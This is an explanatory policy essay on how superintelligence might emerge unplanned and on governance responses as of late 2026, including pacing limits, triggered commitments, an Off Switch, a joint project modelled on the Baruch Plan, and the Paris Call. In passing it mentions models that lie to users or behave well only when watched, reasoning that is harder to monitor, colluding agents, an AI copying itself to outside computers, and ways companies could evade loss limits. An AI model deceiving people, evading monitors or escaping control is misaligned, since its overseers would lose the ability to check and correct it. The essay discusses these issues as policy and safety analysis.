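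The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive people. Scher and colleagues note that models already lied to their users in 2025, so that clause, read literally, could ban products in everyday use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. The bill is a national moratorium and has the weaknesses of any national halt, but it would also require the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

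President Trump opposes a halt. In the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Days later he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The two governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name is misleading. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

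The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced the start of a US-China dialogue on AI by 11 November. Talks and an incident channel resemble the confidence-building measures that come first in the staged plan proposed by Scher and colleagues. The summit outcomes that the White House announced did not include a limit on training, a register of chips or inspections.

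## How superintelligence could emerge unplanned, and whether that leaves control to chance

No treaty limits AI training as of December 2026, so companies, their customers and individual governments make separate decisions about how AI develops. Together, those decisions could lead to superintelligence even if nobody decides to create it on agreed terms. AI companies could automate their own research, many limited AI agents could combine into a much more capable whole, or institutions could hand over decisions to AI until people no longer direct what happens. These developments can happen at the same time.

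### AI that does AI research

Superintelligence could emerge through a series of ordinary business decisions. A laboratory first lets AI write code because this saves its engineers time. As the AI improves, the engineers let it run experiments, and later let it choose which experiments to run. Checking the results by hand then becomes the slowest part of the work, so the laboratory checks less, and its rivals do the same to keep up. Eventually AI does most of the research that produces the next AI, and a routine model release turns out to be superintelligent.

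Some of the improvement doesn't require a decision to automate research. Genewein and colleagues point out that everyday use of AI also produces things that help improve its successors, such as software tools, proofs and solved problems, which developers can use in later training. Division of labour helps too, much as Einstein could work on general relativity because other people grew his food.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released some of the best public evidence of how fast the underlying models are improving. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

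$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

Those two values come from OpenAI's record. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese press report on the post, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At a loss of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki thinks abilities may jump again at 0.68 to 0.70.

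In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

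However, the loss leaves out a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

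Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary human research then took effect at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again as that backlog of research runs out, whereas a feedback loop between AI and AI research could keep it falling fast.

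Better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR had deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

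People still do much of the work. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. An agent with a 46% chance at each task would finish a project of five such tasks in a row unaided only 2% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to check forecasts based on benchmark scores. The forecasts implied that AI could reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those it managed inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. This is a good reason to distrust the one-year extrapolation, but not to doubt that research has sped up, since an assistant that needs frequent help can still save a lot of time.

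The speed-up could also feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed. The second is less certain, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and extra labour doesn't supply them. Progress has roughly doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the strictest version of the concern, but a chip shortage could still slow progress later.

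Progress depends heavily on whether each improvement speeds up or slows down the next. Suppose the first of ten equal improvements takes a year. If each makes the next 1.2 times as fast, all ten take about five years. If research instead gets harder and each takes 1.1 times as long as the one before, they take about 16 years. Genewein and colleagues expect slow physical experiments and chip manufacturing to limit how fast this cycle can run. They also doubt that developers can measure superhuman performance well enough to keep improving it.

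### A capable whole made of lesser agents

A company that trains a more capable model can at least test it before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how general ability could first appear in a "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents that each fall short of AGI.

They illustrate the idea with a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. The first agent takes the request and divides up the work. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and the fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

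A network like this could grow into something much more capable through the following steps:

1. Businesses buy cheap specialised agents because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks.
2. Shared communication standards let agents from different companies find one another and exchange work.
3. Better software for dividing up tasks lets larger groups of agents work together.
4. The network becomes able to do nearly everything people can do, and with more agents and faster links it outperforms large organisations.

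Genewein and colleagues describe how groups of AGI agents might become superintelligent. The agents could form fully automated companies, or trade in markets where prices guide what each agent does. They could also coordinate much better than people can. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so a company would need few layers of management.

Tests of single models could miss all this. Suppose a dangerous task has five parts, and each of five agents specialises in a different one. Each agent does its own part correctly 95% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. An agent working alone completes the task about 0.15% of the time, so a laboratory that tested the agents one by one would find all five harmless. But a team that sends each part to the right specialist succeeds about 77% of the time.

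The final jump might not involve a new model either. Tomašev and colleagues say that a patchwork AGI could emerge suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks to agents. A treaty that limited training runs would not cover that. If the agents belonged to a hundred different firms, company safety policies might not apply, and it would be hard to say which firm was responsible for any harm. People could also supply missing skills by doing narrow jobs for the network without knowing its purpose.

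Tomašev and colleagues suggest detecting a patchwork AGI by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They concede that it may not arrive at a clear moment, in which case observers would have to watch for trends instead of a threshold.

The patchwork hypothesis relies on specialisation, but there has been little so far. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and that most of the benefit comes from working in parallel. Single models have also improved a great deal since 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. A single model may therefore reach AGI before any patchwork does. Superintelligence could still emerge from a group, because copies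 of a strong model can form a group at least as easily as weak specialists can.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them do so.

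Suppose a benefits office starts having AI draft decisions for officials to sign. The drafts are nearly always right, so the officials begin to skim them, and the office stops teaching new staff to decide cases from scratch. Ten years later nobody there can do the work without AI. A minister who wanted to put people back in charge would have to accept slower and worse decisions for years. Meanwhile other offices and companies have done the same, and only AI can keep up with the letters, contracts and appeals their systems generate.

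Falling costs add to the pressure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An institution that kept people in charge of such work would pay a premium that grew every year.

Handovers of this kind can also lead to superintelligence, because people may let AI systems set research budgets and enforce AI rules. Those systems could then approve ever more capable successors without any person having considered whether superintelligence should exist.

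The argument does not require any AI to malfunction, since each system could do exactly what its owner asked. But it predicts a series of steps by institutions, and nobody has yet seen the whole series happen. Lawmakers can also interrupt it by reserving some decisions for people, as they do with jury verdicts. Institutions tend to change slowly, so automated research may produce superintelligence long before they have handed most of their decisions to AI.

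### Evolutionary futures

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't count. An evolutionary future doesn't have to be bad, because the definition concerns only whether the dominant actors would have picked it beforehand.

Agriculture is Assadi's main historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When the two kinds of society fought over land, the farmers usually won. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history,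 but Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

Whether superintelligence would be a similar case depends on what people would otherwise have chosen. If most governments and companies would gladly have agreed to build it, its arrival would be unplanned but not evolutionary. The current pace of AI development fits the definition better. In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories all said it should be slower, but so far none has been able to slow it alone.

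Competition could also change who chooses the future. Assadi imagines a world run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those that worked hardest would multiply, and traits that didn't help them compete would disappear. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds might cease to be conscious. If somebody later ended the competition and chose a future deliberately, the choice would reflect values that competition had already altered.

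Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. It might form by agreement or by conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar boom could take a country that already has 15% to something like 95%.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could achieve the same without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States likewise agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
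- **A strong defensive advantage** would let a community ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Even rational states find it hard to coordinate. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land 60–40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might use its new land to demand more, and it has no way to prove it won't. Assadi discusses technologies that might help, such as reliable lie detectors and jointly built machines that enforce treaties, though either partner could sabotage the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a cheat in software for inspecting nuclear warheads, and the winner's program accepted objects containing only a tiny amount of fissile material.

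Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability. Let $G$ stand for world government, $C$ for strong coordination, $D$ for a strong defensive advantage and $E$ for an evolutionary future. Then

$$P(E)\ \ge\ P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }G,\ \text{no }C).$$

Assadi doesn't recommend any numbers, so the ones here are invented. If the three probabilities on the right are 90%, 60% and 80%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 43%. Someone who accepted the first and last figures would have to be 93% confident of strong coordination to lower that minimum to 5%.

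The formula leaves out futures in which humanity first goes extinct or loses power to uncontrolled AI. If the chance of such a future is 20%, the chance of an evolutionary future falls to about 35%. Together, these give at least a 55% chance that people would fail to choose their future.

The 43% figure is a minimum because none of the three conditions guarantees that people will choose their future. A world government might let competition continue, for example, or collapse after a century. But the formula assumes that competition always leads to an unwanted future when all three conditions are absent. If there were a 30% chance that competition happened to produce a future people would have chosen anyway, the figure would fall to 30%. Assadi is also considering the very long run, whereas superintelligence may arrive within years. Coordination is the only one of the three conditions that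 anyone could plausibly bring about by then.

### The argument from chance

The worry about unplanned emergence can be set out in four steps:

1. Without a common choice, competition and accident determine whether, when and in what form superintelligence arrives.
2. Neither competition nor accident reliably favours what people value.
3. The result would be hard to reverse.
4. So whether people keep control of superintelligence is left to chance.

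If superintelligence emerges unplanned from competition, only part of the outcome is left to chance. Accident might decide which company is ahead when a system becomes dangerous, or whether an engineer notices a fault in time. But competition consistently favours systems that are cheap, fast and profitable. Similarly, someone who abandons a vegetable garden can't say which seeds will blow in, but can confidently predict that fast-growing weeds will crowd out the lettuces.

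The argument requires only that the process deciding the outcome is not aimed at keeping people in control, so the process need not be random. Selection may be worse than a lottery, because it can favor less careful companies. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. One spends heavily on safety and grows 20% a year, while the other grows 30%. The careful company's share of their combined business falls from half to 31% after ten years and 17% after twenty, whereas a fair lottery would have kept its chance of winning at half.

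But selection is easier to change than luck, because people can alter what it rewards. If insurers charged reckless companies more, or customers paid extra for reliability, careful companies could grow faster than reckless ones. A more accurate conclusion is that control depends on whether the systems that win the competition happen to be ones that people can control.

Put this way, the conclusion leaves open how likely a bad outcome is. If nine out of ten competitive processes of this kind left people in control, no one would have chosen the result, but many people would accept those odds. Showing that unplanned emergence is dangerous requires arguing that people are unlikely to stay in control, and most objections to the argument try to show that the odds are good.

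### Whether good order can arise without a plan

The English language works even though nobody designed it. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this kind of pattern spontaneous order, and saw another example in markets, where prices coordinate millions of strangers. Science also has no central planner. On this view, a world with many AI developers might do better than any committee could, because a committee would know far less than all the developers together.

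These examples work well for people because those affected do the selecting, and because mistakes do little enough harm that others can learn from them. Speakers drop words that others don't understand, buyers stop paying for bad products, and scientists abandon results that nobody can repeat. Superintelligence meets neither condition very well. Most people who would bear the risk are not customers of AI companies, and if the first serious mistake were irreversible, nobody could learn from it. People would also lose influence over the selection if AI did more of the buying and research, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

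The fishers of Alanya show that good order can arise without a central authority, but they planned it by discussing a problem and agreeing on rules. People also agreed on the limits on CFCs and the protocols that direct internet traffic. Tomašev and colleagues also want to use markets to keep AI agents safe, but these markets would be deliberately designed. They would be cut off from the open internet and real financial systems and would keep records of each agent's reputation, and people would check actions before they affected the outside world. The success of decentralised systems is therefore a good argument against putting one authority in charge, but a weak one against making any common plan.

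### Whether a gradual arrival leaves time for correction

If superintelligence comes in small steps, people can watch each one and fix what goes wrong. New technology has normally developed this way, and the process has worked reasonably well for AI so far. Developers release a model, users find its faults, and the next version has fewer of them.

How well governments can keep responding to dangers as they emerge depends on speed. A government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law can deal with a danger that takes ten years to develop, but not one that takes a year. The pace of AI progress can also change abruptly. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, then fell quickly. Developers also have to notice the danger, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant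 to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

A slow arrival carries its own risk that no single step will look worth stopping. Every year the imaginary benefits office could defend its latest change as a small improvement. To correct a gradual process, somebody must decide in advance how far is too far and have the power to act when that point comes. People still have to make that decision together, though a slow arrival makes it easier to reach.

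### Companies and laws that already steer

AI development is partly under control. Companies test their models, governments regulate some uses, and in late 2026 leading developers began to discuss shared limits in public. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to push loss and other measurements past certain points until they can better understand and monitor AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Sam Altman says the laboratories had already agreed, in accords with the White House, to establish safety standards.

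Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss but show how companies could get around it. A model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite measured loss but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also build up an overhang of better training methods, or keep improving existing models through later training, which Larsen and colleagues think might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen and colleagues would therefore add limits on research into training methods and have an independent body judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not specify.

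As of early December 2026, these limits are mostly proposals, and Anthropic was approaching its threshold for dramatic acceleration while they appeared. If developers and governments made them binding, superintelligence would no longer emerge unplanned, and the first premise of the argument from chance would be false. The proposals are therefore early attempts to make a common choice, not evidence that it is safe to do without one.

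### Whether systems will turn out aligned anyway

Competition might produce aligned AI. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files, so companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do what people intend. If ordinary training is enough to produce such systems, unplanned superintelligence could be safe without anyone coordinating.

This objection is strong because it identifies a case in which selection favours systems that serve human interests. But customers can reward only the behaviour they see. A system that behaved well only when watched would sell as well as one that always behaved well, and telling the two apart is getting harder in at least some respects. According to Huxiu's report on OpenAI's figures, parts of GPT-6.2 Astra's written reasoning have become harder to monitor. Genewein and colleagues list reliable evaluation of superhuman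 systems, including their safety and alignment, as an unsolved problem.

Customers also reward a system for serving them, whether or not it harms others. An AI that deceives a rival's AI to win contracts for its owner is still aligned with its owner. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents can collude or fail to coordinate in ways nobody could predict from the agents' individual properties. Default alignment would therefore help most where one company's research produces one dominant system, less in a network of many agents, and least where institutions hand decisions to AI that already does exactly what they ask.

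### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

Agriculture made life worse for early farmers, but their descendants include billions of people who are literate, well fed and likely to reach old age. People 5,000 years ago would probably have judged farming differently from people today. Assadi accepts that the world contains many good things even though competition produced much of it, and leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

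The remaining concern, which Assadi discusses, is "value erosion", Allan Dafoe's term for a future that competition makes permanently and drastically worse than it could have been. Such a future could still be pleasant. But there is no reason to expect the traits that win competitions to be exactly the ones that make life worth living, and if the best possible future is many times better than a good one, even a partial mismatch could lose most of the value.

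The history of farming also offers little reassurance. The benefits of farming took thousands of years to reach most people, and they never reached the hunter-gatherers whom farmers drove off their land. People facing superintelligence are in the position of those hunter-gatherers, except that they can see the change coming and might still be able to negotiate about it.

Someone who cares only about results could reasonably prefer an unchosen future to a badly chosen one. Assadi warns that efforts to prevent value erosion may fail, because if competition shapes history, people have little power to redirect it. Such efforts may also do harm, since a world government strong enough to stop competition could become a tyranny that no outside rival could challenge. Assadi thinks coordination among several powers may be more promising. People who also value having a say in their future lose something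 when the outcome is unchosen, even if it turns out well, but they would lose that say just as surely if a small group chose for them.

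## What planning deliberately would involve

Governments and companies can plan for superintelligence without first agreeing whether to build it. Planning means settling in advance who will decide, what evidence they will use, and what power they will have to stop the work. Mountaineers similarly agree at base camp who will lead the climb and that everyone will turn back at two o'clock, without deciding whether they will reach the summit.

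The same plan can end in building superintelligence or in refraining from it. Suppose a body may approve a superintelligence only after independent tests show that people can correct it. If a system passes, the body can approve it, and if none does, it keeps refusing. The choice of tests matters a great deal, because a standard that no system could meet amounts to a ban. Much of the dispute about building would become a dispute about the standard, but people who disagree about building may still agree on who should judge.

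### Commitments triggered by evidence

A triggered commitment is a promise to take a stated action if stated evidence appears. For example, a company might promise to stop training any model that can copy itself to outside computers without help. To be useful, the promise needs a measurement, a threshold, a schedule of tests and somebody other than the developer to judge the results. Barnett and Scher suggest thresholds for keeping a model's weights private, such as the ability to make AI research five times faster.

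A promise to stop when dangerous AI appears can appeal to people who disagree about when that will be. Someone who thinks it is decades away gives up little by making the promise.

The threshold has to be well below the level at which danger begins, because AI keeps improving between tests. If an ability doubles every $d$ months, developers test it every $a$ months and need $b$ months to act, and danger begins at level $D$, the threshold should be no higher than

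$$T = D\cdot 2^{-(a+b)/d}.$$

With two months between tests, one month to act and a doubling time of four months, the threshold should be at most 59% of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two months, it should be at most 35%. A threshold that was cautious when a company chose it may therefore be too high a year later, which is a concern now that AI research is speeding up.

A developer can also withdraw a promise it made only to itself. Anthropic had a triggered commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and it dropped that commitment without needing anyone's permission.

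### An Off Switch

A promise to stop achieves little if nobody can enforce it on everyone. The Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose would give some legitimate authority the legal powers, technical means and institutions to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities. Governments could build the switch now, before they agree on when to use it.

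A system for halting AI could be used in several ways. An emergency response might shut down one AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would stop dangerous development more broadly, and a moratorium could last for decades. The simplest version of the system would cover only the United States, and Barnett and Scher ask whether a president would have the legal power to halt AI tomorrow. They acknowledge that nobody had a detailed design when they wrote in 2025. The draft treaty that Scher and others published later that year supplies much of that design.

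Somebody would also have to decide when to use the switch. False alarms would be expensive, but missing a real danger could be fatal. As an illustration, suppose three independent bodies each have a 90% chance of recognising a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in any year:

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a false alarm each year |
|---|---|---|
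| Any one body | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree gives up little safety and prevents nearly all the false alarms. Real bodies would do worse, since they would read the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes. A state losing the race would also have a motive to raise a false alarm.

Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt AI will cause extinction should want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorists and stolen models. That is a good argument for building one soon, because once thousands of groups hold copies of a dangerous model, no authority could find them all. The switch would need protection, because hackers or a misaligned AI might use it to shut down systems that people rely on for defence.

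### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom's idea of differential technological development is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It can help even if the technological completion conjecture is true, because people can still influence which capabilities come first.

A general slowdown is not always the safer policy. Suppose scientists are eight years from being able to engineer a devastating plague and 12 years from a vaccine system fast enough to stop it. People would be vulnerable for four years. If governments halved the speed of all research, those times would double to 16 and 24 years, and people would be vulnerable for eight. If governments instead sped up only the vaccine research by 50%, the system would be ready in eight years and the gap would disappear.

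For superintelligence, the protective technologies include alignment methods and ways to monitor chips. But it can be hard to tell which research is protective. *Superintelligence 27* considers one candidate, brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulations might inherit human values, but the research could first produce an AI based on the brain's design but without human values. If emulations came first, people would still face a second transition, from emulations to AI. Alignment research can also speed up AI. Safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which then made chatbots good enough to sell.

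Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons favour attackers. Their argument is persuasive against a plan that only speeds up defence, but less of a problem for one that also slows the dangerous work.

### A joint project and the Baruch Plan

States could also pool their chips and researchers in a single international project and agree not to run any others. That agreement is essential, because members who kept their national projects would only have added another competitor to the race. CERN's members need no such agreement, because discovering a particle first gives a country no power over the others.

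The closest precedent is a plan for nuclear energy that Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to large reactors. It would license safer uses and do its own research to understand new dangers before anyone else.

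The core of the plan came from a report by a group of American officials and scientists who thought inspection alone would fail. An inspector at a national reactor has to guess what its owners intend, but if only the authority may run large reactors, any other large reactor is a violation, whatever its purpose. A joint AI project with the sole right to conduct large training runs would have the same advantage.

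Baruch added that states that broke the rules should be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. His proposal also kept the veto. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

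The dispute about who should move first would be easier to settle for AI. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the Soviet Union risked being permanently behind. Neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence to give up, and Chinese companies are probably only months behind American ones, so both countries could stop at the same time. The leader would still lose its lead, but that is much less to give up than a monopoly.

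The problems of secrecy and the veto would be almost the same today. Stalin had a secret bomb programme and did not want foreigners inspecting his country, and today's governments would be just as reluctant to open military data centres to inspectors. The vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty make it easier for the United States and China to join but harder to punish either one. Conduct during the talks also matters. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, which is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet delegation.

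AI also differs from the bomb in two ways that Baruch didn't have to consider. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might turn on its owner, so even the likely winner of a race has a reason to prefer a joint project, provided its leaders take that danger seriously. But AI also has a commercial market, which atomic bombs did not have in 1946. AI companies and their investors would have to give up their most ambitious work, and they would lobby hard against a joint project.

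### Aims for a plan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer a list of aims for judging such proposals. They don't defend one political outlook. Instead they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people who start from different outlooks. They arrive at 12 aims in four groups:

| Group | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe superintelligence eventually, and its benefits soon; good safety techniques; the ability to stabilise the world if cooperation is about to fail catastrophically; little chaos |
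| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; cheap good deeds get done; no needlessly large shifts of wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of conscious digital minds; coordinated limits on creating new minds |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; fast decisions, or a slower pace of development; rules that can adapt |

A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so in fairness she should also share the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for the rule that people should do good deeds that take little sacrifice. The rule reflects how rich the world might become. If the world economy were about 75 times as large as in 2017, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year, so whoever controlled that wealth would need to be only slightly generous.

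The population aims address a problem no existing government has faced. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, one of them could create a majority overnight.

Some of these aims conflict. Stabilising the world in an emergency might require intensive surveillance or a single global authority, which would concentrate power. Bostrom and colleagues don't say which aim should come first, so planners would have to choose. The aims also include eventually developing safe superintelligence, so the list isn't neutral about building it. Someone who wants to relinquish the technology would reject that aim but could accept most of the others.

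### Work that cannot wait

An aligned superintelligence could presumably plan better than people can, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that some problems can wait for one. For example, there is less reason to spend heavily on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But the paper argues that some opportunities will close before superintelligent advice arrives.

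A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or a company. That group would then control superintelligence once it existed, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

Institutions are also slow. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a negotiation that long would span 90 years' worth of change. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that speed. AI could help with drafting and analysis, but officials would still need to sleep, consult their governments and win elections.

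A fair deal is also easier to reach while neither side knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. If the value of power to a state rises with the square root of its share, a guaranteed half is worth about 71% as much as the whole. Each state should then accept an even split until it thinks its chance of winning everything is above 71%.

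The winner could break this deal, so sharing would have to begin before anyone won, perhaps through joint control of the largest data centres. Still, the argument is a good reason to start talks while the race is close.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The most prominent agreement is the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies among its first signers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the list. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

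The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to install ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This is a small version of an Off Switch, but each company holds its own, and the text sets no conditions for using it. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the most urgent tasks, but the Canadian version leaves it out. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

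At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks and to put it under independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. The appeal does not specify who the overseers would be or whether they could stop a company. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

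The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a more immediate safeguard. She said that, as a condition of buying an AI model, a government should be able to cut off its country's access to it in an emergency. This would help a small state if an AI agent were attacking its banks, but it wouldn't protect the state from a superintelligence that another country had failed to control.

Outside assessors now have access to two of the leading companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

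The assessors could supply the evidence that a triggered commitment needs. But if one of them found a dangerous model tomorrow, nothing in the Paris Call would clearly require the company to shut it down. American policy doesn't fill the gap either. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement AI executives signed with President Trump in September as mainly about self-regulation.

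### Concentrated power

People who could stop any AI project in the world might use that power to protect their own company or country, and might never give it up. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an Off Switch, but argue that the switch is less dangerous than letting one country win the race and impose a halt on everyone else, especially if a treaty holds every member to the same rules.

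The danger depends on what other powers the planners have. A body that can only stop projects can't build a superintelligence for its own use. A joint project that also polices everyone else is more dangerous, because its leaders would have both the technology and the means to prevent competition. Baruch's authority would have combined these powers. Separate bodies for building and policing would be safer, as would halts that expire unless several states vote to renew them.

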